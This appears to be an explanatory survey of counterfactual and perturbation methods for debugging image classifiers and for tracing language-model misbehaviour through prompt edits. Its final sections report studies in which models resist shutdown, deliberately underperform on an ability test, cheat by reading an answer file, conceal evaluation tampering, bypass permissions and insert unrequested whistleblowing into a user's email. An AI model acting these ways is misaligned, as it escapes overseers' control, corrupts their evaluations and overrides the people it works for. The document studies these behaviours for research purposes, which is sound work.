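An auditor who changes only the gender in each application has already decided that gender is worth testing, but some faults come from features that nobody thought to test. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified skin-cancer classifier that gave higher melanoma scores to photographs with surgical markings on the skin. The markings cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1 to 45.8 percent.

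A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the markings can test this by adding them to clean photographs and rerunning it. A spurious signal is known if the developer can name it before looking at any explanation. If it is unknown, the developer has to notice it from the explanation.

### Models with a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help developers find faults they did not suspect. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. To create models with this kind of fault, they altered the training images of one class. In hand X-rays, for example, they gave the pre-puberty class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They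 also used knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

They then checked that each model had really learned to depend on its signal:

spurious score = share of images outside the altered class that the model moves into it when the signal is added

They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

The team tested three kinds of explanation on these models. Gradient maps highlight the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the output. Concept scores measure how strongly the output responds to a concept, such as a wrist, that the developer defines with example images. Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

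Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of how similar two gradient maps look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four gradient methods on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Maps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map marking only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
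| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they did not isolate the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the researchers pasted one onto an image and ran a normal model, even though that model did not rely on the tag.

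The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's situation, in which none of her images contains the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not lead her to suspect a fault. The figures support this less clearly, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so their maps of the two models did look different. But the engineer has only one model, so she cannot make that comparison. Even if she could, a difference would not show that anything was wrong, because two normal models from different training runs might also produce different maps.

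Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripe when the researchers supplied examples of them, but did poorly on the blur. When the researchers tested only the regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores did not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. Training-example rankings worked only if the developer started from an image with the signal and noticed that the top-ranked training images had it too. The researchers also tried proposing concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This method isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they examined and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

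### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. A control condition showed the model's predictions without explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
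|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation method led unwarned participants to reject a spurious model. Among those who were warned, only participants who saw concept scores did. However, gradient maps and concept scores lowered unwarned participants' median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks both results as statistically significant. A rating of 3 suggests doubt, which might prompt a developer to investigate further, but the task ended with a rating and a written reason, so it did not test this.

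Only 51 of the participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The study is therefore better evidence about people in general than about experienced developers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that attribution maps can identify spurious signals. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this work assumed the developer already knew about the fault. That assumption partly explains why attribution maps look more successful in published demonstrations than in user studies.

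The 2022 experiments did not include learned masks or counterfactuals, so they do not show that those methods fail too. The spurious score is itself a perturbation test, and it confirmed dependence on the blur as well as on the tag. The gradient maps could not isolate the blur even when the researchers knew where to look. But the researchers could run the perturbation test only because they had planted the signals and knew what to add.

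### Counterfactual images against a plain grid

A counterfactual search needs only a target output, so it might produce a change that the developer never thought of. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn more from counterfactual images than from a model's predictions alone. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to its type, but its posture and the background were not.

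Their classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image. It turns an image x into features z = φ(x) and calculates the score w·z + b. A counterfactual is then

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

where α sets the size of the step and the score changes by α × (w·w). The classifier produces its own counterfactuals this way, so there is no separate image generator that could introduce changes of its own.

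The researchers recruited 240 people without specialist knowledge and analysed the responses of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, and another saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network. The comparison group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted into five columns by the model's score. Everyone judged whether each of five named attributes was relevant to the model.

The counterfactual group answered 84.5 percent of the questions correctly and the grid group 80.8 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The concept group answered about 32 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing. The next table compares the first two groups and shows how often changing a single attribute flipped the model's prediction.

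| Attribute | Relevant to the model | Predictions flipped | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 41.7% | 86% | 100% |
| Colour | Yes | 7.1% | 59% | 82% |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.9% | 93% | 90% |
| Background | No | 2.6% | 96% | 79% |
| Posture | No | 3.5–3.6% | 70% | 71% |

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid. Many participants dismissed colour because they had seen both blue and red animals of each type and expected a relevant feature to separate the types completely. A partial influence is easier to see in a row where the same animal changes colour as the score rises.

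But the counterfactuals also made more people wrongly believe that the background mattered. The background changed slightly along each row, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that it was relevant. A developer can test such a belief by changing only the background.

The flip rates show that this check also has to record which way each edit moves the prediction. Changing an animal's posture flipped almost as many predictions as changing the block shape, but the posture flips went in random directions, while shape changes moved the score more consistently towards one type.

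Naming the five attributes made the task easier than a real investigation. Participants did not know which attributes mattered, but they did not have to think of colour or background themselves.

### Experts and generated medical images

An expert may recognise a change without being given a list. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit by DeGrave and colleagues, who combined generated counterfactual images with dermatologists' judgement to examine five skin-image classifiers. The classifiers used lesions' pigmentation patterns, as dermatologists do, but also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance, like background blur, has no outline for a map to highlight, so showing two versions of the whole photograph may reveal it better.

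A difference between an image and its counterfactual can also come from the image generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to separate the classifier's decision boundary from the generator's learned tendencies and the side effects of the search. If a generator was trained on melanomas that appeared mostly in reddish photographs, it may redden the picture whenever it adds one, even if redness doesn't affect the classifier's output. To test whether it does, the developer would have to change only the colour balance and run the classifier again.

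Rahman and colleagues tried to measure how reliable such audits are. Their generator has a control for each of seven features that doctors use to assess moles. They raised one control from 0 to 1, held the other six fixed and recorded how the classifier's melanoma score changed. To test the audit, they trained extra classifiers to detect one feature each, so they knew what the audit should find.

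In its first test, the audit failed to identify the feature a classifier had been trained to detect, a blue-whitish veil, and pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation instead. This was partly because the two groups of training images differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. The researchers then paired images that were alike in the other six features and trained 16 new classifiers covering four features. The audit identified the right feature for all 16, while concept scores did so for 11.

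The controls still changed more than they should. Raising pigmentation increased the measured veil by more than twice as much as it increased pigmentation. The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which should teach a model nothing about melanoma, and even these gave statistically significant responses. The melanoma classifiers' response to the pigmentation control was about four times as large. That difference in size is better evidence of real dependence than a significance test alone.

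This audit can measure a model's reliance on seven named features, but surgical markings are not among them. An open-ended counterfactual might reveal that the model relies on these markings, but only if the generator can draw them and someone recognises them.

### Practitioners with several tools

Developers rarely work from a single type of explanation. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a tool that combined error tables, gradient maps and written summaries of the features a model used. The model classified ten species of bird, and the researchers had planted faults in its training data. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other bird appeared with one.

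Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. They found 3.5 on average, along with suitable corrections, and the best found seven. The study had no comparison group, so these figures don't show how many bugs the practitioners would have found from the photographs and error rates alone. The researchers also raised four failures with the participants after letting them explore freely. The published plots leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs.

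Most participants investigated wrong predictions. They generally did not consider that a correct prediction might rest on a bad feature until the researchers nudged them. An unknown spurious signal often produces such correct predictions, because the model gets the right answer as long as the signal is present.

Some participants found these faults by accident when they saw maps of correctly classified birds beside the mistakes. Five used the written summaries, where "cactus" and "water" stood out as odd reasons for identifying a bird. Participants didn't have to suspect the cactus beforehand, but the summaries depended on crowd workers describing what they saw in the highlighted regions, and those workers might never have mentioned a background blur.

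The tool's what-if page searched for existing photographs with or without a chosen feature instead of generating counterfactual images, and only half of the practitioners used it. One participant decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for more examples of that. Editing the colour and rerunning the model would have been a stronger test.

These user studies all date from 2022 and involved small image classifiers. Image generators have improved since then, so the results are a better guide to the difficulties developers face than to what current tools can do.

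### Letting a program propose the changes

A program can try many changes that a developer would not think of. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) does this with SPIRE, a method for photographs in which people have already outlined every object. For a pair such as a tennis racket and a person, SPIRE takes the photographs that contain both, covers the person with a grey box and counts how often the model changes its answer about the racket. The model changed its answer in 63 percent of these photographs.

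Plumb and colleagues ran the test on about 2,700 pairs of objects. For 29 of them, hiding the second object changed the prediction at least 40 percent of the time. A developer would be unlikely to suspect some of these pairs. For example, a model used sheep to detect birds, although birds were no more common in photographs with sheep than in others. In another case, a cat made the model less likely to predict that a photograph contained a tie.

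The grey box could itself cause some of the changes, so checking the result on unedited photographs helps. The model detected 86.6 percent of rackets in photographs with people but 41.2 percent in those without. A gradient map of one photograph, by contrast, could have led a developer to think the person did not matter.

SPIRE can find only objects that somebody has outlined. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement by using captions. One model describes a photograph, a language model changes one part of the description, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The classifier then runs on the edited version. The language model can change the subject, other objects, the background, adjectives or the type of image, such as a painting instead of a photograph.

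LANCE tested four classifiers on 15 kinds of object. Its edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 79.9 to 74.0 percent. In one comparison, passing the photographs through the generator without any edit barely affected accuracy, so the generator alone did not cause the drop. In the other, changing random words in the captions had mixed effects, from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 6.1.

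Some edits change the correct answer. Human reviewers judged the original label still plausible for 95 percent of a sample of 50 edited images. If about 5 percent of the labels are wrong, those errors could explain much of the four-to-eight-point drop.

The patterns in particular classes are more useful to a developer than the overall drop. By grouping similar edits, Prabhu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" changed by an average of 40 percentage points when the colours of the background changed. Replacing a car with a bus changed the model's confidence in "seat belt" by 31 points. The model also recognised a dog sled less reliably when other breeds replaced the huskies. The captioning model or the language model named these features, so the developer did not have to. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss changes that are hard to put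 into words. They did not test whether developers find more faults with it.

### Repairing the fault

Once a developer has found a spurious signal, perturbed instances can also help to remove it. To make people less useful as a clue that a photograph contains a racket, Plumb and colleagues cover the people in some photographs and the rackets in others, then retrain the model with equal numbers of each added. If they covered only the people, every grey box would appear beside a racket, and the model might learn that a grey box means a racket.

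Repairing the 29 patterns together raised average precision, a score out of 100 for detecting the objects, only from 46.2 to 47.3. This was measured on unedited photographs, weighted so that the second object was equally common with and without the main one. On the original mix of photographs, average precision fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7, because the spurious clues did help there.

The repair worked much better on a model that distinguished runways from streets. Hiding the aeroplanes had changed its prediction for 50.7 percent of runway photographs. Retraining raised average precision on the balanced test set from 48.9 to 83.2, while the score on the original test set fell from 95.0 to 92.8. A developer who checked only the original test set would have thought the repair had made the model worse.

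### Testing the explanation method first

Before relying on an explanation method, a developer can plant a signal in a copy of the model and see whether the method finds it. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, gradually train a model to respond to a small added pattern and save copies along the way. As the model relies more on the pattern, a faithful explanation should mark more of it. In one example, the correlation between the model's reliance on the pattern and how much of it the explanation marked was 0.98 for a simple gradient map and 0.61 for LIME.

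The more common deletion test can mislead. On a model that looks for security flaws in code, deleting the top fifth of words chosen by either of two gradient methods lowered the score by about 72 percent, less than the 88 percent drop from deleting a fifth at random. He et al. report that developers' tools for finding spurious signals work much better with explanation methods that pass their gradual tests. A method that passes can still miss a different kind of signal, so it makes sense to plant several kinds, including one without a clear outline, such as a blur.

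### When a perturbation can reveal an unnamed signal

What a perturbation can reveal depends on where the proposed changes come from.

| Source of the change | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds or removes a chosen signal | How much the model depends on that signal | Anything the developer did not choose |
| A program removes each labelled object in turn | Unsuspected dependence on any of those objects | Tags, blur and other unlabelled features |
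| A language model edits captions | Unsuspected dependence on things a caption can describe | Features that captions leave out |
| A counterfactual search aims for another output | Any visible change that the generator can make | Changes that nobody notices or can interpret |

The choice matters for the engineer with the knee X-rays. If none of her images has a hospital tag, removing parts of them cannot reveal that the model depends on one. A counterfactual search might reveal it, because adding a tag is an easy way to change the output. This can work only if the generator has learned to draw tags, perhaps from the model's training images, and the search does not reject the tag as unrealistic. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this use, so it is plausible but unproven.

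If the search draws a tag, the engineer has a suspicion she can test. She can add the tag to one copy of each X-ray in a fresh set and a harmless mark of the same size to another copy, then compare how many predictions move towards the suspected class. Without the copies that have the harmless mark, she could mistake a general sensitivity to marks for dependence on the tag.

Tables are easier to search because their columns list things to change. Suppose the bank's files also record the branch where each person applied. A developer can change each column in turn across all the applications, without suspecting any of them first. If the model relies heavily on the branch, many decisions will flip when the branch is changed. But suppose one branch rounds every income to the nearest thousand, and a neural network has learned to treat round figures as a sign of that branch. No column records the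 rounding, so changing the branch would not reveal that the model uses it. The developer would have to think of testing 40,000 against 40,010.

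## How do prompt edits show why a language model misbehaved?

A loan model returns a decision, so a developer can easily see whether raising an income from 40,000 to 40,010 changed it. A language model usually returns free text that differs from run to run. To find out why it misbehaved, the developer first has to define the misbehaviour as a yes-or-no question about a single response, such as "Does the reply invent a file name?" The developer then runs the prompt many times, edits one element of it, runs the edited prompt the same number of times and compares how often the answer is yes.

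### Explaining a rate instead of a decision

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, give a formal version of this procedure. They treat the language model and a classifier that scores its responses as one system. The system generates a set number of responses to a prompt S, and a function f combines their scores into one number, such as the average score or the share of toxic responses. For a threshold t, a set of prompt elements E explains the behaviour if

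f(S) > t, but f(S without E) < t, and no smaller set within E has the same effect

The last condition keeps irrelevant words out of the explanation. Goethals and colleagues list four obstacles that older counterfactual methods face with generated text.

| Obstacle | Solution |
|---|---|
| Free text is not a single decision | A classifier turns each response into a score |
| Text has order and grammar, but older methods treat an input as a set of separate features | The analyst chooses the elements, which can be words, sentences or whole documents |
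| Something has to take the place of a removed element | Underscores mark the gap, or the analyst substitutes a paraphrase |
| The same prompt produces different responses | The method compares scores across many responses |

In one example, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Their average sentiment was negative, but when the word "horrible" was removed, the average of another 100 stories was positive, so the word explains the negative average. Many of the new stories were still negative, though. If the developer had required very negative stories to be rare, removing "horrible" might not have been enough. An explanation therefore has to include the score used and the threshold for misbehavior. If a prompt produces toxic text in 3 or 4 percent of responses, the average score would reveal little, so the developer would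 count toxic responses instead and set the threshold near zero.

The search masks each word in turn, then tries larger groups of the words that were not enough on their own. Goethals and colleagues ran it on news headlines that had led two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, to write mostly right-leaning articles. They looked for explanations, meaning sets of words whose removal brought the share of right-leaning articles below half. These averaged 1.12 words for Llama and 1.04 for OLMo.

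With only ten articles per version, some explanations will be due to chance. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60 percent of the time, masking a word that has no effect will still give four or fewer right-leaning articles out of ten about one time in six.

A change in rates also doesn't show what one particular response would have been under the edited prompt. Working that out requires an assumption about the random choices that produced the response. Beckers (2026) argues that the existing method for working it out is ambiguous, partly because it represents a model with random output as a deterministic one. A developer who wants to make a fault less common usually needs only the rates.

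### CHIVE, an automated investigation

Goethals and colleagues start from a behaviour that somebody has already chosen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated that choice as well. Their pipeline, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
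2. Screen. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 and appear in at least 30 percent of the responses go forward. The screening model also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. Each experiment collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one.
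4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations with an average of at least 8.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random × max, rounded down) + min

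Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the part in brackets is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, a drop of 83 percentage points that is far too large to be chance.

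Renaming the function is an unusually clean edit because it changes neither the calculation nor the correct answer. In further edits, names such as "upper" and "lower", which suggest a range just as "max" and "min" do, also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

Other investigations traced misbehavior to instructions in the prompt. One model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt had told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

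Karvonen and colleagues use the measured behaviour rates as ground truth rather than the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between, which makes it less likely that chance decides a label. The false claims are plausible because the agent had considered each edit worth testing.

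An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90 in fees ($0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification), excluding the cost of running the model under study. A lighter version, with 10 responses per prompt and fewer experiments, cost about $0.90 per investigation, or roughly $26,000 for 28,330 of them.

The thresholds make CHIVE better suited to common faults than to rare ones. A behaviour that appears in 1 percent of responses will usually be absent from a sample of 30, and the screening step would reject it anyway. Even an edit that eliminates a behaviour with a 30 percent rate lowers that rate by only 30 percentage points, which is too little for the claim to count as true.

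### Can tools that read activations predict the effect of an edit?

The measured edits can also test explanations from other sources. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it helps an observer predict the model's output on altered inputs. If "the parameter names misled the model" is a useful explanation, a reader should be able to predict from it that renaming the parameters will remove the error.

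Karvonen and colleagues used this test on three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, tool access changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every configuration with Gemma as the model under study, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for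 a second model under study, with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model optimised the prompts and settings overnight.

The tools affected the answers. For randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder's output indicated that Gemma was probably generating an integer between min and max, which helped the predictor. In other cases, the output misled the predictor or left out the relevant information. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

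In earlier tests, similar tools had helped agents find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason for the difference. Such training leaves strong traces in a model's activations, so a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of Gemma's error was already visible in the prompt, and the predictor had to work out its effect.

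The tools may still be useful despite this result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, but developers use these tools mainly when no clean edit is available. The test also covers fairly simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations.

They still advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. Anthropic uses the tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In one card, it reported that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, and testing that requires an experiment. Most of these case studies also don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so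 readers can't tell how much the tools added.

### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

Models usually fail when asked for the smallest edit that would change their own answer, and Mayne and colleagues suggested that fixing this might require new training objectives. CHIVE's data makes it possible to train a model to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on this objective.

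Both models became better at judging whether a hint in an exam question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had changed their answer, although their training included no data of this kind. They also improved on new investigations, including some based on simulated conversations from an automated auditing tool. On these, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same material.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model and a Llama model on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The improvement therefore did not seem to come from the models having special access to their own workings. Models trained to write full explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

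### The choice of edits affects the result

A simulatability score depends on which altered inputs the observer is given. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured this with yes-or-no questions. An observer saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Language models wrote some of the altered questions, and others followed fixed rules, such as changing "all" to "some", replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact.

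Explanations usually helped a weaker judge model most when the altered question replaced a key term. For a stronger judge, explanations were among the most helpful when the alteration was a change such as "all" to "some". When the altered question added facts, the stronger judge had little room to improve because it was already 63 percent accurate without an explanation, compared with 41 percent for the weaker judge. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

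Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, using explanations from GPT-4.

| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity word | 82% | 84% |
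| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type had only 100 questions, so the differences in improvement between types may be due to chance. Even the overall gain of two points may be chance. However, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, so the explanations increased people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

CHIVE's result could also have depended on its choice of edits, because Karvonen and colleagues filtered out vague, confounded and unreproducible cases. When they repeated the test on the unfiltered claims, the tools still did not help.

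### When a behaviour has several causes

Gemma's error had one dominant cause, but other behaviours have several, including one that Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Why did my model do that?*. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to improve a company's email asking investors for funding. One of the company's files showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning about the surveillance to the email, a behaviour the team calls whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance details with routine content, the rate fell to zero.

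They then changed possible causes one at a time.

| Edit | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles | 35% |
| Remove the statement that the workflow is automated and rarely reviewed | 51% |
| State that investors face no financial harm | 54% |
| Add a legal assessment that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| State that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
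| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but the model still warned investors in about a third of runs. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers combined several edits.

Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 points, so a developer might have concluded that the country didn't matter. Singh and colleagues tested the move again after removing the ethical and legal concerns. They also varied a sentence saying that the company's investor materials did not identify the client.

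| | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about investor materials kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

Removing the sentence alone had almost no effect, and changing the country alone lowered the whistleblowing rate by 5 points. Making both edits lowered it to 3 percent, well below the roughly 14 percent expected if the separate effects added up. Apparently, either the original country or the sentence was enough to sustain some of the whistleblowing, just as several single resets in the loan example left the refusal in place.

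A strong cause can hide part of a weaker one's effect, even when the two work independently. Suppose the ethical content alone triggers a warning in 60 percent of runs and the country alone does so in 15 percent. With both in the prompt, the warning rate is 1 − 0.40 × 0.85, or 66 percent. Removing the country from the full prompt lowers the rate by 6 points, but removing it after the ethical content has been removed lowers the rate by 15 points.

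Testing every combination of eight possible causes would take 7,680 runs at 30 responses per combination. A developer can use fewer runs by removing the strongest cause and retesting the others in the remaining prompt. A developer can also add one cause at a time to a prompt that contains none of them.

When only the recipient of the email changed, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. If ethical objections alone explained the disclosures, the rates should have been more even. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model also responds to whether the recipient could lose money by acting on incomplete information.

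The order of importance was different in the model's own explanations. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it cited investor protection in every whistleblowing run, legal compliance in 97 percent and ethics in 84 percent. When the researchers asked it to rank the reasons, it most often ranked human rights first.

A reader commenting on *Why did my model do that?* objects to inferring motives from such results. The reader argues that a prompt activates one of many patterns of reasoning, and that the edits show which settings activate which pattern rather than a fixed motive behind the behaviour. The measured rates are the same under either interpretation, so a developer can report that ethical content raised whistleblowing by 30 points without claiming that the model cares about ethics.

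### Separating rival explanations for shutdown resistance

An edit is most informative when rival explanations predict different results. A dispute began in 2025 over models that avoided being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the experiment at the centre of the dispute, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, went on to answer later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

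Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested two explanations for why Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini resisted shutdown. The models might have been avoiding shutdown for its own sake, or they might have been trying to finish the problems, as instructed, when shutdown got in the way.

| Edit | Expected if the model avoids shutdown for its own sake | Expected if the model is trying to finish its task | Result |
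|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown has priority over the task, and how to comply | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | No resistance |
| Also state that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | Resistance continues or grows | Resistance stops | No resistance |
| Request shutdown only after the task is finished | Resistance continues | No resistance | No resistance |

The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. The results are evidence against a drive strong enough to override clear instructions in these three models, but they don't rule out a weaker preference for survival that the instructions outweighed.

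Schlatter and colleagues' own edits gave less clear results. An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the prompt added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

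Critics also object that a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task can still be dangerous. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after shutdown, so a capable model could learn to resist shutdown whatever its goal is. This is a standard argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous, and it does not require a survival drive. An instruction that stops resistance to shutdown may also not prevent other harmful ways of completing a task. Defenders of the DeepMind reading reply that a problem developers can fix with a clear instruction is less serious than a goal that persists across tasks regardless of the prompt. The prompt edits cannot settle this part of the dispute, because both sides accept that the task influenced the behaviour and disagree about how dangerous that is.

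*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that none of the models had to cause serious harm in order to continue, and that one study of one task is weak evidence for how models would behave in a catastrophe.

### When an edit changes too little or too much

The main weakness of prompt edits is that the developer controls the words but not how the model interprets them. Singh and colleagues ran into this problem in a test where a document said that a model scoring above 50 percent on arithmetic would lose that ability through further training. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5 percent of runs. It may have done so to protect itself, or because it misread the document as an instruction to do badly.

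To check, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. In its written reasoning, it often acknowledged the sentence but gave more weight to the document, so the remaining underperformance was not clear evidence of self-preservation. More thorough edits, which made clear that nobody was asking for a low score, reduced the rate to 4.2 percent in R1 and from 31.6 percent to zero in o3. Singh and colleagues attribute nearly all of the underperformance to confusion, though they are less certain about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning. One of the edits moved the threat into a list of deleted text while making clear that it still applied. The models may have treated the threat as cancelled in some runs anyway, which would also have reduced any self-preservation.

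An edit can also introduce a new cause of the misbehavior. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it cheated in 76.8 percent of runs by reading the file that contained the answer. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment lowered the rate to 56.5 percent. However, the model's reasoning also mentioned hacking puzzles more often, in which looking for such a file is part of the game. This probably encouraged cheating, so the drop may understate the effect of no longer presenting the task as an assessment.

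Sometimes the developer can measure an unintended change directly. R1 concealed tampering with an evaluation in 46.9 percent of runs when a note attributed the tampering to an earlier copy of R1, but in 7.4 percent when the note came from an employee. Lower credibility of the employee's note probably explains little of this difference, because Singh and colleagues found that R1 expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning at similar rates in both cases (12.2 percent for the earlier copy and 16.6 percent for the employee).

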